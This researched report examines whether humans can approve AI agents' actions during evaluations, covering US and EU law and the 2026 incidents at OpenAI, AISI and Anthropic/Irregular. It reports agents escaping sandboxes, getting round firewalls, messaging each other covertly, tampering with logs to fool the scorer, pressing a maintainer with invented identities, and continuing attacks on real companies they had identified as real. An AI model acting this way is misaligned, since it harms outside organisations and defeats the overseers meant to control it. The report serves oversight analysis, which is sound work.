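# Can people approve the actions of AI agents during evaluations?

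## Agent evaluations and the proposals for human approval

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent evaluation measures agents' abilities or behaviour by giving them set tasks. AI companies run evaluations on their own models. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research also run them. Some tasks are ordinary programming or research, while others test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems.

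In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents being tested had reached the internet and attacked real organisations. Legislators in Washington and regulators in Brussels responded, and more people called for keeping a "human in the loop". People use that phrase for at least four arrangements. The amount of human work these require varies enormously, because a large evaluation can produce hundreds of thousands of actions in two or three days.

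### One task, step by step

In a simple invented example of an evaluation, testers want to know whether a model can exploit a common flaw in a website. They set up two virtual computers that can reach each other and nothing else. One hosts a web shop with a badly written login page, and the agent works on the other. The testers hide a "flag" in the shop, a random string that the agent can obtain only by breaking in. Then they write a prompt in which they give the agent the shop's address and tell it to find the flag hidden inside and submit it.

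The model replies with a command that scans the shop's address for open services. Software around the model runs the command on the agent's computer and returns the result, which shows a web server. The model's next command fetches the front page, which contains a login form. The agent then tries a username with a stray quotation mark in it. The server returns a database error, which suggests that the shop inserts visitors' input directly into its database queries. So the agent enters a username that makes the query true for every account, the shop logs it in as the administrator, and the agent finds the flag on the orders page. The agent submits the flag, and a scoring program compares it with the correct one and records a pass.

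In this story, an action is any use of a tool, whether a command, a web request or a file change. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Testers usually repeat a task over many runs because the same model may succeed once and fail the next time. The transcript records the agent's messages, its actions and their results during a run. The two virtual computers form the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's actions take effect.

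UK AISI built Inspect, a widely used framework for agent evaluations. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, also from UK AISI, explains that Inspect's software runs outside the sandbox and sends in each command the model issues. Every action therefore passes through a single point. Under a rule of per-action approval, the software would hold each command at that point, show it to a reviewer, and send it in only after the reviewer had allowed it.

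Testers sometimes loosen the safeguards on purpose. Companies train their models to refuse hacking requests and add filters that block such requests. If a model with these safeguards fails to break into the shop, testers cannot tell whether it lacked the ability or the filter stopped it from trying. Someone who later finds a way around the filter will have access to the model's full ability, so testers who want to measure that ability switch the filter off. The agent they test is then more willing to attack than the one the public uses.

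Restricting internet access involves a similar trade-off. An agent may need to download software or read documentation, and UK AISI point out that testers can hardly predict which tools it will need. A sandbox that blocks too much makes a capable agent look weak. AISI also run evaluations that test whether an agent can escape its sandbox.

### The bills in Congress

Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill would apply only to companies that offer outsiders access to an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would require these companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its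 users and shut it down. Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. After such an incident, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, and a company that defied the order would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

The definition of a covered incident includes loss of control over a model, concealment from a monitoring mechanism, and unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage, but only when these happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". In the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors cite the OpenAI model that left its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Because an agent evaluation is structured testing, the reporting duty and the emergency powers,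 read literally, might not cover that event.

The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent on another company's servers has arguably left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". The drafting stamp on the text is from 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), so the drafters may not have had an escape from a test in mind. In an interview on 6 August, Lieu urged Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

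The Stop Rogue AI Act is mainly about the organisations whose networks agents enter. Congressmen Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 9 September (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). It would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance within a year on four tasks: finding every agent on a network, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it in real time, and allowing, denying or revoking its access and actions at any time. Sabin's *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. It added that other AI bills had made little progress in that session of Congress.

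Gottheimer's office promises people "the final say" over what an agent can access or do. A reviewer who clicks through every command would be consistent with a power to deny actions, and so would a standing rule that blocks a whole class of commands.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act covers agents that shop, post and manage accounts for consumers, and has little to do with evaluations. Large online platforms would have to admit these agents on the same terms as the users they represent. CyberScoop reported that the draft bill set the threshold for these platforms at more than 50 million customers or subscribers a month. Agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, and the agents would have to follow their users' directions, avoid foreseeable harm and keep real-time records of their actions. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*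 (2026), which summarizes the June draft, an agent also could not pass on its authority without the user's express consent. The user would approve the delegation to the agent and could revoke it, but would not approve each purchase. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, and Davis Wright Tremaine then described it as pending before the Senate Commerce Committee.

A companion bill, Warner's Secure AI Development Act, would set up a mandatory secure testing environment for the most advanced models before deployment, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). The law firm King & Spalding reads it as giving the federal government access to the models for testing, but no power to approve a release or make a company fix what the tests find. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan want independent audits of large developers,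 according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Senator Josh Hawley announced a bill in late September that would make companies liable for reckless design. At the hearing he chaired the next day, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked for compulsory evaluations during development and internal use, and for companies to preserve the reasoning that agents write down as they work. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) also reports that most Republicans on the panel were reluctant to regulate at all.

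No known bill would require a person to approve each action an agent takes during an evaluation. ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups that endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act praised it for guaranteeing an off switch, which is a much weaker requirement than approval of each action.

### Article 14 and the research exemption

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. It binds the companies that provide these systems and leaves some measures to the organisations that use them. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

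The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Article 14 requires approval before action only when a system identifies someone from biometric data, such as a face. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

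Article 14 would rarely govern an evaluation, because a model being tested in a laboratory is not normally a high-risk system in use. The Act's separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models are more relevant. They require developers to assess and reduce the risks of those models, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office had found the documents both companies volunteered insufficient and had sent formal requests for information.

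Whether the rules apply to those incidents depends on an exemption. Under Article 2(8), as published by the German consultancy DATUREX, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. According to the recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the exemption exists because the law should respect the freedom of science and support innovation. On a plain reading, it covers the OpenAI incident, because the company was testing unreleased models.

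But the same paragraph excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. An agent that breaks into a real company is operating in the real world, but the laboratories had not meant to test it there, so the exclusion may not apply. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told MLex (2026), a legal news service, that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that leaves its controlled environment. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model, including tests of this kind, might itself count as placing the model on the market. It intends to judge case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty", and that the Act needs an update if the broad reading of the exemption is right.

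If an internal test counts as placing a model on the market, as the Commission argues, little remains of an exemption for testing before a model is placed on the market. Uuk's narrower argument would keep contained tests exempt and cover only those that escape containment. Neither argument has yet had a formal ruling. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported in early December that formal investigations could open that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, and a spokesperson said that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. A finding against the companies would concern how they assessed and reduced risk, and would not by itself require them to have people approve an agent's actions.

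### Four meanings of "human in the loop"

The clearest call for human approval comes from ATLAS, a public list of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, maintained by the American non-profit organisation MITRE. One entry, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions*, says that systems should require a person "to approve AI agent actions before the agent takes them". The approver may be a technician or an expert in the business concerned. Other software, including AI agents that audit the first one, may help, but a human makes the final decision. MITRE also recommends matching the degree of oversight to the consequences of the task. The advice is voluntary and addresses deployed systems. An evaluator adopting it would still have to choose among several arrangements.

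A person could approve every action, which is what MITRE's opening sentence means if read literally. A major advantage is that nobody has to know in advance which actions are dangerous. In the web-shop task, the decisive step was a line of text in a login form, which a list of forbidden commands could easily have missed. A reviewer who had read each step would have seen where the run was heading. Approval also comes before the harm, whereas a log can show that an agent sent stolen passwords to a stranger only after it is too late to prevent it. Each step also has a named person who allowed it.

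A person could instead approve only the consequential actions, at what engineers call an approval gate. Most of an agent's actions in a sandbox are routine, such as listing files, reading error messages and rerunning its own code. If software allows these automatically and holds only requests such as contacting a new address or using a password, the reviewer sees few enough requests to study each one. MITRE's remark about consequences supports this arrangement, as does Article 14's requirement that oversight be proportionate to risk. The EU rule on biometric matches is an approval gate required by law, with two reviewers. The arrangement works only if the software holds the right actions, because no person reviews the others.

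Approval can also come before the first run. A senior person examines the tasks, the sandbox, the network rules and the state of the safety filters, and signs off the evaluation as a whole. People make most of the decisions that limit the possible damage at this stage. For example, an agent with no route to the internet cannot attack a company there, whatever command it writes. UK AISI describe their toolkit as a way to support "case-by-case decisions between senior responsible owners and technical leads", and their protocol grades isolation separately for the agent's tools, the host machine and the network. One decision covers every run, and the approver can take days over it and demand proof that the isolation works. However, the approver cannot examine a fault that nobody knows about, or one that appears after the approval.

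Finally, a person could watch the evaluation and have the power to stop it, as in the AI Kill Switch Act and the stop button in Article 14. This does not slow the agents down or require anyone to foresee how a run might go wrong. One person can halt thousands of runs at once, including those whose individual actions looked harmless. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network made the commercial case for Lieu's bill: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast". On this view, companies that can stop their agents can use them for more. But the person has to notice trouble in time to prevent harm, and with thousands of runs in progress, that depends largely on the alarms and monitoring software that direct the person's attention.

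## What happened in the evaluations of July and August 2026

OpenAI (21 July 2026), Anthropic (30 July) and AISI (4 August) each reported that their agents had targeted people and organisations outside a test. Staff at all three could have stopped the runs at any time. AISI's staff did so within about an hour of an alarm. Anthropic learned of one attack about seven months after it happened. OpenAI's staff investigated an alarm in June, traced it to the right evaluation and let the run continue.

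The agents reached the outside world in different ways. OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox, while AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Anthropic's agents were working in a test environment built by Irregular, a company that tests models for the large AI laboratories, and neither company knew that the environment was connected to the internet.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

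OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to turn the weakness into a working attack that captures a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym's developers say that some may be impossible. OpenAI ran the tasks without the filters that block hacking in its public products. The agents' sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could install software from an internal package server running Artifactory, a commercial product. OpenAI tested two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release.

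Agents had been misusing the package server since the spring. In May an agent in training needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on the server asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May some had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. On 26 June agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server, and on 4 July their activity overloaded it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again. Later that day they were also exchanging messages again, this time in directory names on the server.

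OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these runs, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers had a copy of the message board but relied heavily on AI models to read it, so their more detailed breakdowns of who did what are rough.

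OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks mentioned on the board were among the 198 unsolved ones. One agent became a coordinator and assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own attempts.

OpenAI and METR reached different conclusions in their investigations of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the generated flags would have passed.

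On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal internal credentials, and by the afternoon they were running commands on those servers. They then gained administrator-level access to groups of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of the attack, contains 17,613 recovered actions from 9 to 13 July.

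During these evaluations, OpenAI's firewalls blocked direct connections to the internet, and its security software checked for intrusions into the company's systems. On 9 July the firewall stopped one agent from connecting directly, and the agent then went through the package server instead. Nobody was approving the agents' commands, and OpenAI was not monitoring their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. It had used such monitoring mainly on models that write code for its own staff. OpenAI now estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

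People at OpenAI saw parts of the problem early. In late May an internal team observed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June security software flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After the outage, responders discovered an unauthorised administrator account, but the managers running the incident response did not realise that agents were communicating with one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

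The decision of 27 June is a problem for oversight that relies on a person to stop a run. The staff let the run continue even though they had an alarm, a largely correct diagnosis and the means to stop it. OpenAI does not explain their reasoning. One plausible explanation is that scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, so the activity looked like an agent pursuing its task too aggressively.

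Hugging Face was the first to recognise an attack. Its software, which uses language models to sort security signals, connected several that pointed to a break-in. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the attack to a system of autonomous agents but did not know which model the system used. Much of the intrusion had taken place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day.

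OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The alarm that finally led OpenAI to stop the runs came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and was about unusual activity on its own systems. Responders began stopping ExploitGym five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys and took control of one of the machines that the package server ran on.

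The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials that it had found in the agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI realised its own agents were the attacker. The first attempt to stop the runs came eight days after the first command on a Hugging Face server.

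The investigation also found a problem for per-action approval. Some agents replaced part of the software that ran their commands, so the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small tests. The tampering was meant to deceive the scoring program, and METR saw no sign that it was meant to deceive people. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. If METR is right, a reviewer could approve a harmless command and the sandbox could run a different one. The steps that set up the deception did appear in the transcripts, so a reviewer would have had to catch it there.

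### The AI Security Institute

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. It tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and disabled the developers' filters against hacking. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it did not think models with safety training needed that instruction.

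AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine runs, about a fifth of all its runs. Most of the 19 were part of one agent's sustained effort to insert malicious code into an open-source project, which is software whose code is public and that anyone can propose changes to. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code.

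The agent also sent messages to strangers, some with harmful files attached, and planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them. On GitHub, the platform that hosts the project, it left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. All this happened between 25 and 28 July.

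AISI's security team was watching the network for unusual traffic, but AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for this evaluation. The main human decision came before the first run, when AISI chose to allow internet access. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations.

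On the morning of 28 July, the security software flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. The evaluation team began reading the transcripts within minutes and found the malicious code proposal. Within an hour of the alarm, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. The behaviour had begun up to three days before the alarm. Without the GitHub restrictions, the agent might have had no reason to use Tor, and the alarm would then have come later or not at all.

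The maintainer refused the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but warned that in several cases the outcome depended "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

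This is the best evidence from the summer that a person's approval can stop an agent, but the conditions were favourable. The maintainer was judging a proposed change to a project they looked after, and could refuse it without holding up anyone's evaluation. A reviewer approving an agent's commands would see far more requests and know less about each. The agent also responded by treating the maintainer as another obstacle to overcome. Reviewers inside an evaluation could face the same pressure if agents can send them explanations or appeals.

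### Irregular's test environment

Before an AI company releases a model, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations with several models in 48 to 72 hours. In one scenario, an agent helps a dishonest employee of a fictional company get into the company's production database. Irregular normally checks that its invented names do not belong to real companies, but this time the check missed a little-known real domain, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The instructions gave the agent the internal addresses where it should look for the simulated company. Anthropic also stated in its prompt that the agent had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

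In almost every run the agents stayed inside the simulation. But in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and broke in. It collected credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of customer or business data. In all four runs the model eventually identified the company as real in its reasoning but continued the attack. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) adds that the model deleted records.

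The unintended connection also led to attacks in other scenarios. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. In January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task. Anthropic counts four incidents in seven runs, because four of the runs involved attacks on the same company.

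Counting headlines would overstate the number of separate failures. Irregular says that the name collision affected several of its customers, which it does not name, and that the disclosures after 30 July all concern the same underlying issue. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. Where those tests used Irregular's environment, the intrusions resulted from the same fault. The AISI case also involved Mythos 5 but is separate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the two because AISI had deliberately granted internet access. OpenAI has said that the AISI and Irregular incidents were separate from the attack on Hugging Face, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

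Irregular and Anthropic both had evidence of the attacks in their records, but neither was monitoring the runs in a way that revealed the attacks as they happened. Irregular says that ordinary security software flags most of what an agent legitimately does in a hacking test, so the real attacks were hard to pick out. These attacks occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At AISI, they occurred in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and some of its prompts made the task look impossible, so neither figure is a good guide to how often agents misbehave in general.

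PyPI's own security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour. Apart from that, nobody seems to have noticed anything until OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its old transcripts. Anthropic started the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not detected the intrusions. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The January attack was discovered only in August, because the first search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access.

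### Anthropic's second explanation

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The models had been told that they had no internet access, so they arguably had good reason to treat what they found as part of the exercise. By September Anthropic had withdrawn part of that explanation, and it now says that it relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It also identifies two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

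Most of the evidence for biased reasoning comes from the PyPI attack. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result that the model had received during the run, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly described results that way in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. When Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. It stopped using the original route only when told explicitly that the machine was a live host on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays. Anthropic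 cautions that edited replays cannot fully reproduce the original conditions, and that continuing from a run already under way may make misbehaviour more likely.

In the first of two further experiments relevant to human approval, Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after settling on the plan, the model acknowledged that they might in as many as 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by the 250th action and was close to zero around the time of publication. If a reviewer had asked the agent to justify the dangerous step, it would have confidently and falsely said that everything was simulated.

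In the second experiment, Anthropic inserted a message reminding the model to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action. It stopped in 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A person's objection can therefore stop the agent, but in this run the effect faded quickly, so a reviewer could not safely have corrected the agent once and then left it alone.

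The agent's written reasoning also misled one of the new automated monitors that Anthropic tested on the old incidents. This monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, missed the PyPI attack because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A human reviewer who relied on the same reasoning could have made the same mistake.

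In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30% of the time. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently.

### What a reviewer would have had to refuse

Per-action approval would have given a reviewer the chance to intervene in every case, but the need to intervene would have been easier to recognise in some cases than in others. In the AISI evaluation, a reviewer would have seen the agent inventing people and writing to strangers, which should not happen in a test confined to a simulated network. At OpenAI, the first steps looked much like software installation, and the messages between agents were odd directory names on a package server. By the time an agent uploaded a file to Hugging Face, a reviewer who knew that the agents were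 supposed to have no internet access would have clearly seen the problem.

The name collision would have been the hardest to catch, because the agent was contacting a company with the same name as the one in its task. A reviewer who believed, as Anthropic did, that the machines were offline would have had good reason to approve. Blocking the connection, or testing before the first run whether the sandbox could reach the internet, would have worked without anyone having to interpret the agent's behaviour.

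The PyPI run presents a different problem. A reviewer would have had plenty of time to notice what the agent was doing, but would have had to stay alert through more than a thousand requests. The agent reached the internet at its 30th action and decided on its plan between the 60th and 69th, but didn't publish the package until around the 1,400th. In between, it used hundreds of actions trying to get an email address and a phone number.

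The table compares the earliest useful chances to intervene with what actually happened. Times are in UTC.

| Case | Actions to refuse | Connection to block | Signs to notice | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Requests to outside addresses through the package server, from 8 July, 00:06; first malicious upload to Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:35 | Every route from the package server to the internet, before evaluations resumed on 7 July | Network scanning, 27 June; unauthorised administrator, 5 July; messages between agents, 8 July | Alarm on 19 July, 12:03; staff began stopping runs at 17:37 |
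| AISI | Creating false identities, proposing malicious code and messaging strangers, 25–28 July | All sites except those needed to download tools, before the first run | Posts and messages to outsiders, from 25 July | Alarm on the morning of 28 July; all runs ended within an hour; the maintainer refused the code |
| Irregular: name collision | First request to the real company's domain, usually hundreds of steps into a run | All internet access, before the first run | A successful connection to the internet from a sandbox described as offline, before the first run | Nobody intervened during the runs; Anthropic found them by 24 July |
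| Irregular: PyPI package | The plan to publish, actions 60–69; publication, around action 1,400 | All internet access, before the first run | First contact with the internet, action 30; attempts to obtain email accounts and phone numbers, from about action 85 | PyPI removed the package after about an hour; the run continued until it timed out, and Anthropic found it by 24 July |

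## How many reviewers it takes to approve every action

A reviewer can refuse a malicious upload only if someone is on duty when the request arrives and has time to read it. Under per-action approval, that has to be true of every request in the evaluation. A simple formula gives the number of people:

**reviewer seats = actions × minutes per decision ÷ minutes the evaluation lasts**

A reviewer seat is a position staffed at every hour of the evaluation by several people working in shifts. If agents take 1,200 actions in ten hours and each decision takes a minute, one seat can review 600 actions, so the evaluation needs at least two seats. Two are enough only if requests arrive evenly and reviewers never pause.

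Testers can count the actions and the hours from their own records. The time per decision depends on how much a reviewer has to read.

### What a reviewer has to read

Some software can already hold an agent's actions for approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, which lets a person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool.

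The reviewer usually sees the command itself, which may reveal little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that approval prompts show commands but not their effects on files. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. Of the 290 reports analysed in the paper, 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information. In an evaluation, the agent may have written the file itself a few actions earlier, so the reviewer has to open it or remember what it contains. The reviewer also needs to know which addresses belong to the simulated network.

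The decision times in this section are assumptions. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a reviewer can read 20 words in five seconds, which is about one short command. In thirty seconds they can read 120 words, enough for the command, the previous result and the agent's stated reason if all three are brief. In two minutes they could read a short script. People read code more slowly than prose, so these estimates overstate how much a reviewer can read.

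None of them leaves time to read the history of the run. METR found that the transcripts of OpenAI's agents were often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes more than 50 hours to read. A reviewer who starts a shift in the middle of such a run has to judge the agent's actions without having read most of the transcript.

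### An evaluation with 900,000 actions

The example evaluation used from here on is on the scale of Irregular's pre-release testing. It has 3,000 runs of 300 actions each, or 900,000 actions over 60 hours. If a reviewer takes 30 seconds to approve or reject each action, the reviews take 7,500 hours, so the evaluation needs 125 seats staffed around the clock. If each person reviews for six hours a day, each seat takes four people, for a total of 500.

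The number of reviewers needed is proportional to the decision time. At five seconds per decision, the evaluation needs 21 seats, and at two minutes it needs 500 seats, or 2,000 people. If every action needed two reviewers, as the EU requires for biometric matches, these numbers would double.

The assumption of 300 actions per run is close to the numbers in recent tests of hacking ability. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the tasks that OpenAI later used. The models averaged between 54 and 444 calls per task, with a median of 286. A call is one request to the model for its next step, so calls are a good but imperfect proxy for actions. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) allowed each agent 300 turns, with one tool use per turn. Ordinary computer work can take fewer actions. In *WeaveBench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine desktop programs with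 a command line, the best attempt at each task used a median of 76 tool calls and a maximum of 471.

Runs in large simulated networks can be much longer. The three runs that Anthropic's September assessment covers in detail had 1,329, 1,881 and 2,074 actions. In the longest, one of the Claude Opus 4.7 runs involving the name collision, the agent found the real company only at action 1,816. At 30 seconds per action, reviewers would have spent 15 hours approving legitimate attacks before the first request they needed to refuse. These runs were noticed because something went wrong late in them, so they are probably longer than average. If all 3,000 runs had 1,800 actions, the evaluation would need 750 seats.

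The table shows the seats needed over 60 hours, rounded up. The second row has as many runs as AISI's July evaluation, but its 300 actions per run are an assumption.

| Evaluation | Actions | Hours of review at 30 seconds | Seats at 5 seconds | Seats at 30 seconds | Seats at 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 runs of 300 actions | 6,000 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 122 runs of 300 actions | 36,600 | 305 | 1 | 6 | 21 |
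| 3,000 runs of 300 actions (the example) | 900,000 | 7,500 | 21 | 125 | 500 |
| 3,000 runs of 1,800 actions | 5,400,000 | 45,000 | 125 | 750 | 3,000 |

People can approve every action in a small evaluation. Two people could approve all the actions in 20 runs in a working week if each spent 25 hours on it. But even a few runs can include many actions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that testers ran only five times, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens per run.

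The value of review depends on how often there is something to refuse. At Irregular's rate of fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations, with two and a half hours of review per run, reviewers would spend more than 25,000 hours for each run with an incident. At AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122, they would spend about 30 hours. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and examines where to use it. On these figures, reviewers' time is far better spent on a few runs with open internet access and filters switched off than on thousands of runs in a sealed sandbox, if the sandbox really is sealed.

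### The 17,600 actions against Hugging Face

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary of its reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. That is an average of one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days. At 30 seconds per decision, approving every action would have taken an average of 1.4 reviewers on duty around the clock.

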